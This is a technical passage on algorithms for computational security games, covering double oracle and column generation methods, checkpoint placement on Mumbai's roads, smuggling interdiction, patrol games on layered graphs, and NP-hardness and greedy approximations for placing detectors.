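The attacker's total gain is often not the sum of the gains from its individual choices. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that crosses a building while trying to spend as little time as possible in view of sensors hidden by an opponent. When there are few possible sensor placements, they list them all and generate only the robot's routes. But two sensors and 100 possible positions give 4,950 placements. If being in view of both sensors is no worse for the robot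 than being in view of one, the penalty cannot be split into a separate part for each sensor, and storing all the placements takes too much memory.

Their double oracle algorithm generates strategies for both players. In the terms of a security game, it works as follows.

1. Start with a short list of pure strategies for each player.
2. Solve the game in which both players may use only their lists. This gives mixed strategies $\sigma^D$ and $\sigma^A$.
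3. Ask the defender's oracle for a best response to $\sigma^A$ among all defender strategies. Its loss is a lower bound on the value $V$ of the full game.
4. Ask the attacker's oracle for a best response to $\sigma^D$ among all attacker strategies. Its loss is an upper bound on $V$.
5. If the two bounds meet, or differ by less than a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise add both responses to the lists and return to step 2.

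As in column generation, the restricted solution is an equilibrium of the full game once neither oracle can find a strategy that improves its player's payoff. This must happen eventually because there are finitely many strategies to add.

In the triangle game, where a detector at a corner misses only the opposite side, the algorithm can run like this:

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
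|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | ab | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | ab, bc | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A, B | ab, bc | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C | ab, bc, ca | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In round 1, the detector at A catches the attack on ab, so the defender's oracle finds no better strategy, while the attacker's oracle finds bc. In round 2, the defender's oracle finds B. Always playing B then stops both listed attacks until the attacker's oracle finds ca. In ordinary column generation, the restricted value never rises, because only the defender's options are restricted. Here it jumps from 0 to 1 and back, because new defender strategies can lower it and new attacker strategies can raise it, so only the two bounds show how close the algorithm is to $V$.

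The double oracle algorithm does badly on the triangle because it ends up listing the whole game, so it would have been better to solve the game directly. It did much better on the robot's building. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 sensor placements, it took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds, while the full linear program took 8,713 seconds. The full program was running short of memory on that instance, which exaggerates the gap, but on a small grid with 32 placements the times were still 1.9 and 56.8 seconds. The algorithm was also faster on every instance than the version that generates only routes. The opponent's oracle still checked every placement, but the algorithm saved time by storing fewer of them.

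### Checkpoints in Mumbai

After the attacks of November 2008, the Mumbai police began setting up a limited number of checkpoints on the city's roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a route from a landing point on the coast to a target, and the police pick $k$ roads to block. The attacker gains the value of the target if the route avoids every checkpoint, and nothing otherwise.

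The attacker now chooses a whole route, and the difficulty comes from routes that contain several roads. An earlier program, RANGER, computed only the probability of a checkpoint on each road and estimated the chance of capture by adding these probabilities along the route. Jain and colleagues showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose three parallel roads lead from the coast to a target worth 1, and one road continues from there to a target worth 100. The police have two checkpoints. RANGER assigns a checkpoint to each parallel road with probability 101/201 and to the last road with probability 99/201. Adding the probabilities along a route to the far target gives 200/201, which suggests an expected loss of about 0.5.

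But when neither checkpoint is on the last road, which happens with probability 102/201, both are on parallel roads and one parallel road is unguarded. An attacker who picks a parallel road at random has a one-in-three chance of getting through, so the true expected loss is at least $100\times\frac{102}{201}\times\frac13$, or about 17. If the police had always kept one checkpoint on the last road and moved the other at random among the parallel roads, the loss would have been at most 2/3. The sum overstates protection because it counts a day twice when both checkpoints are on the same route.

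RANGER also did badly on road networks from southern Mumbai. It missed the optimum in 90% of trials on networks with 45 intersections and in every trial on networks with 129. The average errors were 215 and 250, in games where the average target was worth 500. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* attributes the difficulty to the indirect way a deployment protects a target, which is by blocking some of the huge number of routes that lead to it.

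RUGGED, the algorithm of Jain and colleagues, is a double oracle algorithm that uses integer programs as the oracles for both sides. The police oracle has a yes-or-no variable for every road and chooses at most $k$ roads to maximize the total weight of the listed routes they block, where a route's weight is its probability times the value of its target. The attacker's oracle solves one integer program per target and keeps the best route. Both oracle problems are NP-hard, but each program includes only the opponent's strategies on the current list. In a network of 252 intersections with four checkpoints, the attacker has at least $10^{12}$ routes and the police have about $10^{10}$ deployments, so there are too many payoffs to write down. RUGGED solved this game exactly in about nine and a half hours.

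Most of that time went into the oracles. *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) introduces SNARES, an algorithm that reduces the time in two ways, the first of which is to start with better lists of strategies. For a single target, the best plan is to spread the checkpoints evenly over a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of roads whose removal separates the attacker's starting points from the target. SNARES therefore samples its first deployments from the minimum cut around the most valuable target, and for each one adds the shortest route that avoids its checkpoints. On test graphs with 50 nodes, this start reduced the average time from 330 seconds to 77. A random start raised it to 435, since useless strategies make every later round slower.

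The larger gain came from calling the exact oracles less often. SNARES first runs a quick search for each player. For the police, it picks roads greedily, one at a time. For the attacker, it runs a shortest-route search that tracks which deployments have already caught the route, so that it doesn't count any of them twice. It runs the exact program only when the quick search finds no improvement, as Gilmore and Gomory did for cutting stock. This cut the time from 330 seconds to 4.5, even without the better start. The attacker's exact oracle ran in 16% of rounds and the police's in fewer than 2%, but the final answer is still optimal up to a small tolerance.

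The times for the network of 252 intersections, in seconds, were:

| Checkpoints | RUGGED | SNARES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.19 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 626.25 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 2,014.14 | 16.19 |
| 4 | 34,344.70 | 30.77 |

The RUGGED figures are from 2011, so newer hardware may explain a little of the difference, but nowhere near a factor of a thousand. SNARES also solved the game on the road network of the whole of Mumbai, which has 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, 7,289 for five, 130 for ten and 101 for fifteen. The problem is hardest with an intermediate number of checkpoints, because the police can do little with very few and can cut off the targets with many, so there is less to decide at either extreme.

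### Smuggling routes as a flow

Bahamondes and Dahan's attacker can be compressed and the Mumbai attacker has to be generated. A third game needs both techniques at once. Guo, An and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow*, considered drug smuggling across the border between the United States and Mexico. The smuggler sends goods along many routes at the same time, and each road $e$ has a capacity $c_e$, the most that can pass without arousing suspicion. The defender can staff $k$ inspection stations. A staffed station $i$ intercepts a share $\tau_i$ of whatever passes it. If the smuggler sends an amount $f_p$ along path $p$ and the defender staffs the stations in $S$, the loss is the amount that arrives:

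$$\sum_p f_p\,\phi(S,p),\qquad \phi(S,p)=\prod_{i\in S:\,i\in p}(1-\tau_i).$$

This formula matches the loss in the inspection game, with paths as targets and stations as detectors. Because the loss is additive over paths, a random choice among several flows causes the same expected loss as their average. The average also respects the capacities, so the smuggler never needs to randomize and can use a single flow, which assigns an amount to each path.

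The amounts on each road do not determine the loss, although recording only those amounts would be far more compact. Suppose two origins, $s_1$ and $s_2$, connect to a junction $v$, from which roads lead to two destinations, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The defender has perfect stations on the road out of $s_1$ and the road into $t_1$. Each of the four roads carries 10 units whether the goods from $s_1$ go to $t_2$ and those from $s_2$ to $t_1$, or the goods from $s_1$ go to $t_1$ and those from $s_2$ to $t_2$. In the first case, every unit passes a station and nothing arrives. In the second, the 10 units from $s_2$ reach $t_2$ without passing a station.

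Guo and colleagues therefore keep the paths, and dualize the smuggler's problem as before. Writing $x_S$ for the probability of deployment $S$ and $w_e$ for the dual variable of road $e$'s capacity, they obtain

$$\min_{x,w}\;\sum_e c_e w_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_S x_S\,\phi(S,p)\le\sum_{e\in p}w_e\ \text{ for every path } p,\qquad\sum_S x_S=1,\qquad x,w\ge 0.$$

The variable $w_e$ is what one more unit of capacity on road $e$ would be worth to the smuggler. The program has a variable for every deployment and a constraint for every path, and a road network has too many of both. The method, *column and constraint generation*, starts with a few of each and solves this small program. It then looks for the defender's best response to the current flow, and for the path that violates its constraint by the most, which is the path with the largest value of

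$$R(p)=\sum_S x_S\,\phi(S,p)-\sum_{e\in p}w_e.$$

The quantity $R(p)$ is the share of the goods that would survive on path $p$, minus the value of the capacity that one unit would use up. If $R(p)$ is positive, the smuggler gains by sending something along $p$, so the method adds $p$ to the smuggler's list. The method stops once the defender's best response is already on the defender's list and no path has a positive $R(p)$.

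A double oracle algorithm could solve the same game, but its attacker oracle would have to return a whole flow, specifying amounts for an enormous number of paths. Searching for one path at a time is much easier. Guo and colleagues also formulate that search as an integer program, but first try a quicker local search that replaces a stretch of the current path with a short detour. For the defender, the quick search is a greedy rule. In their tests on random road-like graphs, the full linear program exceeded 8 GB of memory before reaching 30 nodes. The double oracle algorithm with whole flows could not reach 50 nodes within 30 minutes, or 40 on the densest graphs. Column and constraint generation with the quick searches solved graphs of 60 nodes, with over 40 stations, about 20 of them staffed. That is a small network compared with SNARES, though the Border Patrol had only 39 such movable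 checkpoints along the whole southern border in 2009.

### Games where both players move

The defender's resources stay put in all these games, but in *Layered Graph Security Games*, by Černý, Ling and colleagues, both players move. Each picks a path through a layered graph, where a vertex is a place at a given time and each edge leads to the next layer. The graph grows only linearly with the number of time steps, while the number of paths through it grows exponentially. The payoff depends on whether the two paths come close, and two versions of this payoff behave very differently.

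In the additive version, the attacker incurs a penalty every time the two paths come close. The expected total penalty is a sum over pairs of edges, each weighted by the probability that the defender uses one and the attacker uses the other. Marginal probabilities on edges are therefore enough for *both* players, whereas in the inspection game they are enough only for the attacker. The possible marginals are the ways to send one unit of flow through the graph, which takes only one constraint per vertex, that inflow equals outflow. Dualizing the attacker's side gives a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the graph, and Černý and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time.

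In the all-or-nothing version, one interception ends the attack, as an arrest for drunk driving does. Černý and colleagues give a small example in which marginals are then not enough to determine the attacker's chance of escape. The attacker's trip has two halves, each with an upper and a lower road. The defender picks the upper or lower side at the start and patrols it in both halves, so an attacker who switches sides is always caught. The attacker should therefore take the upper road twice or the lower road twice, each with probability 1/2, and escapes half the time. Each road then has marginal probability 1/2. An attacker who tosses a fresh coin in each half produces the same marginals but switches sides half the time, and so escapes with probability only 1/4. In the additive version the two plans are equally good, because the attacker meets the patrol once on average under either.

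The right choice at the halfway point depends on what happened before it. An attacker who has come through the first half on the upper road knows that the patrol is on the lower side, and should stay on the upper side. A strategy based only on the current position cannot use this information. Černý and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, a reinforcement learning program given only the attacker's current location may be unable to represent any equilibrium.

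Without the compact description, the game is harder to solve. In the all-or-nothing version, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard, and so is finding either player's best response, even when the opponent mixes over only a few paths. Černý and colleagues use the double oracle algorithm, with integer programs as the best-response oracles. They tested it on a 5 by 5 grid and on maps of Lower Manhattan, a state park in New York and the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. The linear program for the full game failed to solve games of modest size within the six-hour limit. The double oracle algorithm solved Manhattan games with around $10^{11}$ paths, typically in a few hundred rounds. Stopping most oracle calls after one second made the Manhattan runs up to about three times faster and barely changed the size of the final lists.

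The equilibria were sparse, using only a tiny fraction of the billions of paths. The final lists were two to five times as long as the set of paths that the equilibrium used, so the algorithm added few paths that it did not need. The theory does not guarantee lists this short. By the properties of basic solutions, neither player needs more pure strategies than the opponent has, but this bound is useless when both have billions.

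Running time depended less on the number of paths than on what the players had to decide. In the state park, where the attacker is a poacher, allowing more time steps sometimes made the game easier to solve. With 21 steps, the attacker could reach a spot right next to a valuable animal habitat, and went there almost every time instead of playing a complicated mixture. On the map of Bakhmut, where one side tries to deliver supplies and the other to intercept them, running time rose only slightly as the number of paths grew from about $10^{26}$ to more than $10^{100}$. The two sides start far apart, so most of the extra paths differ only in early moves that hardly matter. Rewarding the attacker for staying longer in the grid left the graph unchanged but forced the attacker to be much less predictable, and the running times and lists both grew sharply.

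## Solving the pricing problem exactly

The oracle for the inspection game has to choose at most $r_D$ locations to minimize the loss against the attacker's plan:

$$U(S,\rho)=\sum_e\rho_e\prod_{v\in S:\,e\in C_v}(1-p_v).$$

The pricing problem would be easy if the attacker always hit the same pipe. The defender would put detectors at the locations most likely to detect an attack on that pipe. The problem is hard when the attacker's plan spreads over many pipes, because a detector that is valuable for one pipe may be redundant for another. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) reports the same contrast in a family of attack-and-defence games on graphs, where finding a best response takes polynomial time against a single known attack but is NP-hard against a mixed attack.

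### A reduction from vertex cover

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. A polynomial-time translation of a known NP-hard problem into a new problem, called a reduction, shows that the new problem is also NP-hard.

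Bahamondes and Dahan start from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a given graph has a set of at most $k$ vertices that touches every edge. They turn any instance of it into a pricing problem.

1. Every vertex becomes a detector location and every edge a target. A location monitors the edges that meet there, so exactly two locations monitor each target.
2. Every detector misses an attack with probability $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of edges.
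3. The attacker makes one attack and hits each edge with probability $1/m$.
4. The defender has $k$ detectors.

If some $k$ vertices touch every edge, then placing detectors there lets each attack go unnoticed with probability at most $1/(m+1)$, so the loss is at most $1/(m+1)$. If a placement leaves some edge unwatched, the attacker hits that edge with probability $1/m$ and always succeeds there, so the loss is at least $1/m > 1/(m+1)$. The best response therefore has a loss of at most $1/(m+1)$ exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size $k$.

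On a triangle, $m=3$ and each detector misses with probability 1/4. A detector at one corner watches two sides but not the third, for a loss of (1/4 + 1/4 + 1)/3 = 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.25. Detectors at two corners watch the side between them twice and the other sides once, for a loss of (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 ≈ 0.19, which is below the threshold. So covering the triangle takes two corners.

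The pricing problem is thus NP-hard even with a single attack, equal detection probabilities and at most two monitors per target. It is easy if no target has more than one monitor, because a detector at $v$ then lowers the loss by $p_v\sum_{e\in C_v}\rho_e$ wherever the other detectors are. The defender takes the $r_D$ locations with the largest sums. This is the hide-and-seek case from Bahamondes and Dahan's *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2024). The problem is also manageable with very few detectors. For example, three detectors can be placed on the French gas grid in about 94 million ways, and a computer can check them all.

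Because the pricing problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve it quickly on every network if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. It may still be easy on a particular gas grid.

### Whether another algorithm could avoid the problem

For the inspection game, the vertex cover construction also rules out an algorithm that finds an equilibrium quickly on every instance, even one that never solves the pricing problem. If $k$ vertices touch every edge, the defender can always put the detectors there, and the value $V$ of the game is at most $1/(m+1)$. If no $k$ vertices touch every edge, an attacker who picks an edge uniformly at random gets at least $1/m$ against every placement, so $V$ is at least $1/m$. Computing $V$ therefore answers the vertex cover question.

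Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proved a more general result for games in which the attacker hits one target and the payoff depends only on which target it is and whether it is guarded. When the family of all target sets that the defender can guard at once is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for computing the zero-sum equilibrium under any payoffs if and only if one exists for computing the defender's best response to any attack plan.

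One direction uses the idea behind column generation. The attacker's linear program has one constraint for each defender strategy, and a best-response oracle checks them all at once by returning the most violated one. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that a fast check of this kind is enough to solve a linear program in polynomial time. Their algorithm differs from column generation, which has no such guarantee and can need exponentially many rounds in the graph games of *Modelling Network Resilience*.

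The other direction is more surprising, because an equilibrium is the answer to one particular question and the oracle has to answer all of them. Xu's proof uses an equilibrium solver to test whether the defender can guard each target $i$ with probability at least $x_i$, for any list of numbers $x_i$. (Payoffs here are the defender's gains, which the defender maximizes.) Let the defender gain nothing if the attacked target is unguarded and $1/x_i$ if it is guarded. A defender who guards every target $i$ with probability $x_i$ gains exactly 1 on average, whatever the attacker does. So the value of this game is at least 1 exactly when the defender can achieve the required probabilities. (Targets with $x_i=0$ need slightly different payoffs.)

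With one guard and two targets, for example, the test for probabilities (0.5, 0.5) sets both rewards to 2. The defender can guarantee 1 by splitting the guard's time equally, so the test succeeds. For (0.6, 0.6), both rewards are about 1.67, the defender can guarantee only about 0.83, and the test fails. An algorithm that can recognize all achievable lists of probabilities can also find the one with the highest weighted sum, again by a theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver. If the weights are those that an attack plan gives to the targets, this list is the best response.

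Pricing is thus as hard as the family of guardable sets makes it. Xu works through several families:

| Defender's resources | Best-response problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any guard can protect any one target, as with checkpoints at Los Angeles airport | Pick the targets with the largest weights | Polynomial |
| Each guard can protect one target from a limited list | Matching guards to targets | Polynomial |
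| Patrol boats move between places over time to protect ferries | Minimum-cost flow | Polynomial |
| Each guard protects several targets at once | Maximum coverage | NP-hard |
| Screening a passenger takes several tools with limited capacity | Packing | NP-hard |

The equivalence holds for whole classes of games, and a single game can be easier to solve than its best-response problem. In Xu's example, the targets are the edges of a complete graph, and a guard at a vertex protects every edge that meets there. Computing the best response to an arbitrary attack plan is NP-hard, because the attacked edges can form any graph and the defender then faces a vertex cover problem. But if all targets have the same value, then by symmetry the defender's equilibrium strategy is to choose the guarded vertices uniformly at random.

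The direct argument from vertex cover matters because Xu's theorem does not cover interdiction games such as the Mumbai checkpoints, where the attacker chooses a route. The inspection game does not meet the theorem's conditions either, since all attacks count equally and two detectors protect a pipe better than one.

### Turning the product into linear constraints

Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers, can often solve NP-hard problems of useful size. In the pricing problem, the natural whole-number variables are $x_i=1$ if the defender puts a detector at location $v_i$ and $x_i=0$ otherwise. But the loss contains products of miss probabilities, and a linear program can't include products of variables.

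Bahamondes and Dahan get around this by building each product one factor at a time. Put the locations in any order $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and let $u_{e,i}$ be the probability that an attack on target $e$ escapes all the detectors at the first $i$ locations. Write $p_{i,e}$ for the detection probability of $v_i$ if it monitors $e$, and set $p_{i,e}=0$ if it does not. Then

$$u_{e,i+1}=u_{e,i}\,(1-p_{i+1,e}\,x_{i+1}).$$

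This still multiplies $u_{e,i}$ by $x_{i+1}$. But $x_{i+1}$ has only two possible values, and two linear inequalities can take care of both:

$$u_{e,i+1}\ge u_{e,i}\,(1-p_{i+1,e}),\qquad u_{e,i+1}\ge u_{e,i}-x_{i+1}.$$

If $x_{i+1}=0$, the inequality with the subtraction says that $u_{e,i+1}$ is at least $u_{e,i}$, so a location without a detector cannot lower the escape probability. If $x_{i+1}=1$, the subtraction makes the right side zero or negative, and only the inequality with the multiplication matters. It allows $u_{e,i+1}$ to fall by the factor $1-p_{i+1,e}$ and no further. The whole program is

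$$\min_{x,u}\;\sum_e\rho_e\,u_{e,n}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_i\le r_D,\qquad u_{e,1}\ge 1-p_{1,e}\,x_1,$$

together with the two inequalities for every target and every later location, $0\le u_{e,i}\le1$ and $x_i\in\{0,1\}$. The inequalities only set lower limits, but the solver is minimizing, so it pushes each final $u_{e,n}$ down to its limit. The exceptions are targets that the attacker never hits, which don't affect the loss.

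Take the pipe from the first section, which two detectors can monitor with detection probabilities 0.5 and 0.8:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $u_{e,1}$ | $u_{e,1}\times0.2$ | $u_{e,1}-x_2$ | $u_{e,2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The last column is the larger of the two before it, and in each row it equals the true escape probability.

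For the French grid, the program has 828 yes-or-no variables and about 800,000 variables $u_{e,i}$, which is still far smaller than the list of all placements. Most of the $u_{e,i}$ are unnecessary, because $u_{e,i}$ stays the same at every location that does not monitor $e$.

### How branch and bound finds the best placement

The standard way to solve such a program is *branch and bound*. The solver first lets each $x_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1. This *relaxation* is an ordinary linear program. It still allows every valid placement, so its optimal value is a lower bound on the loss of the best placement. If its solution is all whole numbers, that solution is the best placement.

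Otherwise the solver picks a fractional $x_i$, creates one branch with $x_i=0$ and another with $x_i=1$, and solves the relaxation of each. It keeps splitting branches this way while keeping track of the best integer placement found so far, and discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than that placement's value.

Suppose four locations are joined by six pipes, one between each pair. The attacker hits each pipe with probability 1/6, and the defender has two perfect detectors. In the relaxation, the defender can put half a detector at every location. Each pipe then has half a detector at each end, so the relaxed loss is 0. No real placement achieves this, because the pipe between the two locations without detectors is always unwatched.

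The solver branches on A. With a detector at A, the three pipes among B, C and D remain, and one detector is left to split among those locations. Each unit of detector reduces the sum of the three escape probabilities by at most 2, so the sum is at least 1 and the loss at least 1/6. With no detector at A, the pipes from A to the other three locations each depend on a single monitor. Two detectors can cover at most two of these pipes, even fractionally, so the loss is again at least 1/6. Detectors at A and B achieve 1/6, which proves the placement optimal after three linear programs.

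On larger networks, the speed depends on how tight the relaxation is, and weak detectors loosen it. Suppose that $u_{e,i}=1$ and a detector at the next location detects attacks with probability 0.1. If $x_{i+1}=0.1$, both inequalities allow $u_{e,i+1}$ to fall to 0.9, the full effect of a whole detector. The relaxation can therefore spread the defender's detectors over ten times as many locations with almost no loss of effect. Subtracting $p_{i+1,e}\,x_{i+1}$ instead of $x_{i+1}$ would remove much of this slack. The change is safe because, when $x_{i+1}=1$, the right side becomes $u_{e,i}-p_{i+1,e}$, which is never more than $u_{e,i}(1-p_{i+1,e})$.

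If the solver runs out of time, it still has the best placement it has found and a lower bound on the optimal value. The placement's value differs from the optimum by at most the gap between that value and the bound.

### Smuggling routes: a convex program and a tree

Guo and colleagues face the same kind of product in their smuggling game, where a staffed station $i$ intercepts a share $\tau_i$ of the goods that pass it. Their pricing problem is NP-hard as well. They keep the product but move the yes-or-no variables into the exponent:

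$$\min_x\;\sum_p f_p\prod_{i\in p}(1-\tau_i)^{x_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_i\le k,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

A station with $x_i=1$ contributes the factor $1-\tau_i$, and one with $x_i=0$ contributes 1. If every $\tau_i<1$, each product therefore equals $\exp\left(\sum_{i\in p}x_i\ln(1-\tau_i)\right)$. This is convex in $x$ because the exponent is linear, and a sum of such terms with nonnegative weights is also convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so branch and bound still works, with a convex relaxation in place of a linear one.

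The program needs only one variable per station and none for the partial products, but the solver must handle a nonlinear problem at every branch. The formulation relies only on the fact that miss probabilities multiply, not on anything about the roads, so it would suit the inspection game equally well.

Guo and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks whose roads form a tree once the destination is removed. In a tree, only one path leads from the source to each junction. Stations on that path reduce everything that arrives at the junction by the same proportion, so they don't affect the best way to place a given number of stations beyond it. The algorithm works from the far ends of the tree back to the source. For each junction and each number of stations, it records the smallest amount of goods that can get through the part of the network beyond. At a junction with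 several branches, it tries the ways of dividing the stations among them.

Suppose 10 units travel along one road to a junction, where 6 continue on one branch and 4 on the other. A station on the first road would intercept half of the goods, and a station on either branch would intercept 80% of the goods on that branch. With no station on the first road, the least that can get through is 10 units with no stations on the branches, 5.2 with one (on the larger branch) and 2 with two. A station on the first road halves these amounts. If only one station is available, it should go on the first road, which lets 5 units through instead of 5.2. If two are available, both should go on the branches, which lets 2 units through, whereas one on the first road and one on the larger branch would let through half of 5.2, or 2.6. The best single station is not part of the best pair, so the algorithm has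 to keep a separate record for each number of stations.

### Air marshals and guards that protect their neighbours

The air marshals' problem has a different structure. Each marshal flies a tour of several flights, and Jain and colleagues assume in *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* that at most one marshal may be on any flight. The reduced cost of an assignment is therefore a sum over the flights it covers. Their algorithm, ASPEN, finds the best assignment by solving a network flow problem. Each marshal is one unit of flow, each tour is a path through its flights, and each flight's cost is its share of the reduced cost. The minimum-cost flow gives the best new column.

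Minimum-cost flow problems can normally be solved in whole numbers without branching, but the limit of one marshal per flight can break this property because it links paths that are otherwise separate. Jain and colleagues give an example with five flights, three marshals and five possible tours, which cover flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1. Assigning half a marshal to each tour would cover every flight exactly once and use only 2.5 marshals. But only two whole tours can be flown without two marshals sharing a flight, so at least one flight is always unprotected. The best plan picks one of the five possible pairs of tours at random, which covers each flight with probability 0.8. ERASER-C, the algorithm behind the IRIS system, wrongly gives every flight a coverage probability of 1 because it works with probabilities for flights and never constructs the assignments.

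The marshals' game is not zero-sum, so ASPEN also has to consider which flight the attacker will prefer. For each candidate flight, it uses column generation to solve a separate linear program that requires the attacker to prefer that flight, and it keeps the solution that is best for the defender. To avoid solving every program, it first computes an optimistic bound for each flight from a simpler model that ignores most of the scheduling rules. Column generation inside a branching search is called *branch and price*. With 200 flights, 600 tours and ten marshals, ASPEN generated 126 columns on average, while the same method with standard bounds generated 1,532 within a limit of 30 minutes. On problems with 1,000 tours of five flights each and ten marshals, ASPEN needed about 940 columns, out of as many as $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible assignments.

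In other settings overlap is unavoidable. A camera sees several rooms, and a police officer can reach several nearby buildings. Gan, An and Vorobeychik, in *Security Games with Protection Externalities*, study guards who protect their own post and all neighbouring targets. They prove that finding the defender's best strategy is NP-hard. In their basic model, protection is all or nothing, and a second guard near the same target adds nothing. Their algorithm, CLASPE, can therefore replace the long chain of variables $u_{e,i}$ with a single yes-or-no variable $c_i$ for each target, which records whether any guard protects it. If $g_i$ is the number of guards whose range includes target $i$, and the defender has $K$ guards, the constraints are

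$$c_i\le g_i,\qquad c_i\ge g_i/K.$$

If no guard is in range, the upper limit forces $c_i=0$. If two guards are in range and $K=3$, the lower limit is 2/3, which forces $c_i=1$.

The lower limit is needed because this game is not zero-sum either. CLASPE, like ASPEN, assumes in each linear program that the attacker prefers a particular target, and guarding that target makes it less attractive. Its weight in the pricing problem can therefore be negative, and without the lower limit the solver could guard the target without counting it as guarded. In a zero-sum game all weights are nonnegative, so counting a guarded target as unguarded never improves the objective and the upper limit is enough. The inspection game with perfect detectors simplifies in the same way. The whole chain for a target reduces to requiring that its escape probability be at least 1 minus the number of detectors that monitor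 it.

Gan and colleagues found their exact program relatively slow, so CLASPE, like SNARES, runs a greedy search first and solves the exact program only when that search finds no improving column.

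## Fast approximate best responses and their guarantees

A greedy search settles one detector at a time and never revisits a choice. SNARES and CLASPE use such searches to save time, but they still run an exact program before they stop. If the exact program is too slow to run at all, the defender needs to know how far the greedy answer can be from the best one. An *α-approximate best response* to the attacker's plan $\rho$ is a placement $\hat S$ with

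$$U(\hat S,\rho)\le\alpha\,U(S^*,\rho),$$

where $S^*$ is a best response and $\alpha\ge1$. With $\alpha=1$ the answer is exact, and with $\alpha=2$ it may let through twice as many attacks as necessary. For greedy searches in the inspection game, the provable $\alpha$ depends on how much the detectors duplicate each other's work.

### Each extra detector helps less

Suppose an attack on target $e$ escapes the detectors in $S$ with probability $u(S,e)$. A new detector at $v$ that monitors $e$ multiplies this probability by $1-p_v$, which lowers it by $p_v\,u(S,e)$. This reduction shrinks as detectors are added, because $u(S,e)$ shrinks. On an unmonitored pipe, a detector with detection probability 0.8 cuts the escape probability from 1 to 0.2. If a detector with probability 0.5 is already there, the same addition cuts it only from 0.5 to 0.1.

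In general, if $S$ is part of a larger placement $S'$ and $v$ is in neither, then

$$u(S,e)-u(S\cup\{v\},e)\;\ge\;u(S',e)-u(S'\cup\{v\},e)\;\ge\;0.$$

If $v$ does not monitor $e$, both differences are zero. The total loss $U(S,\rho)$ is a sum of these escape probabilities with nonnegative weights $\rho_e$, so it has the same property, which is called *supermodularity*. The expected number of detected attacks, $\sum_e\rho_e-U(S,\rho)$, rises by as much as the loss falls, so its gains shrink as detectors are added. This makes it *submodular*.

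Let $\Delta_S(v)=U(S,\rho)-U(S\cup\{v\},\rho)$ be the benefit of adding a detector at $v$ to the placement $S$.

### Adding detectors or removing them

Bahamondes and Dahan use two greedy algorithms for the pricing problem. *Forward greedy* starts with no detectors and keeps adding the detector with the largest benefit until it has placed $r_D$. *Reverse greedy* starts with a detector at every location and keeps removing the one whose removal raises the loss least, until $r_D$ remain.

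The two can give different answers. Suppose there are six targets, and the attacker hits all of them. Location A monitors targets 1, 2 and 3, B monitors 4, 5 and 6, and C monitors 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every detector has detection probability 0.9, and the defender has two detectors. The losses are:

| Detectors | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| A or B | 3.3 |
| C | 2.4 |
| C and A, or C and B | 1.32 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
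| A, B and C | 0.24 |

Forward greedy places its first detector at C, which monitors the most targets. It then adds A or B, which tie, and ends with a loss of 1.32. If it adds A, targets 2 and 3 each have two detectors and target 6 has none. Reverse greedy starts with detectors at A, B and C. Removing C raises the loss by 0.36, while removing A or B raises it by 1.08, so it removes C and leaves the optimal placement {A, B}.

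Forward greedy does better in other cases. Suppose location C monitors three targets that the attacker always hits. Three other locations each monitor one of these targets plus a side target of their own, which the attacker hits with probability 0.1. Detectors are perfect, and the defender has only one. Forward greedy picks C, the best location, which leaves a loss of 0.3 from the side targets. Reverse greedy starts with detectors everywhere and removes C first, because the other locations already cover its targets. It ends with one of those three locations and a loss of 2.2. As the probability of hitting each side target approaches zero, the ratio between the two losses grows without limit.

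Both algorithms are fast enough that the defender can run both and keep the better placement. To place 25 detectors among the French gas grid's 828 locations, forward greedy compares about 20,000 candidate additions in total. Reverse greedy has to remove 803 detectors and compares about 343,000 candidate removals, which is why Bahamondes and Dahan also considered forward greedy.

### Curvature and the bound for reverse greedy

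Reverse greedy failed in the second example because C looked useless while the other detectors were in place, although it was the most useful detector on its own. *Curvature* measures the largest such discrepancy over all locations:

$$c=1-\min_v\frac{\Delta_{\text{rest}}(v)}{\Delta_\emptyset(v)}.$$

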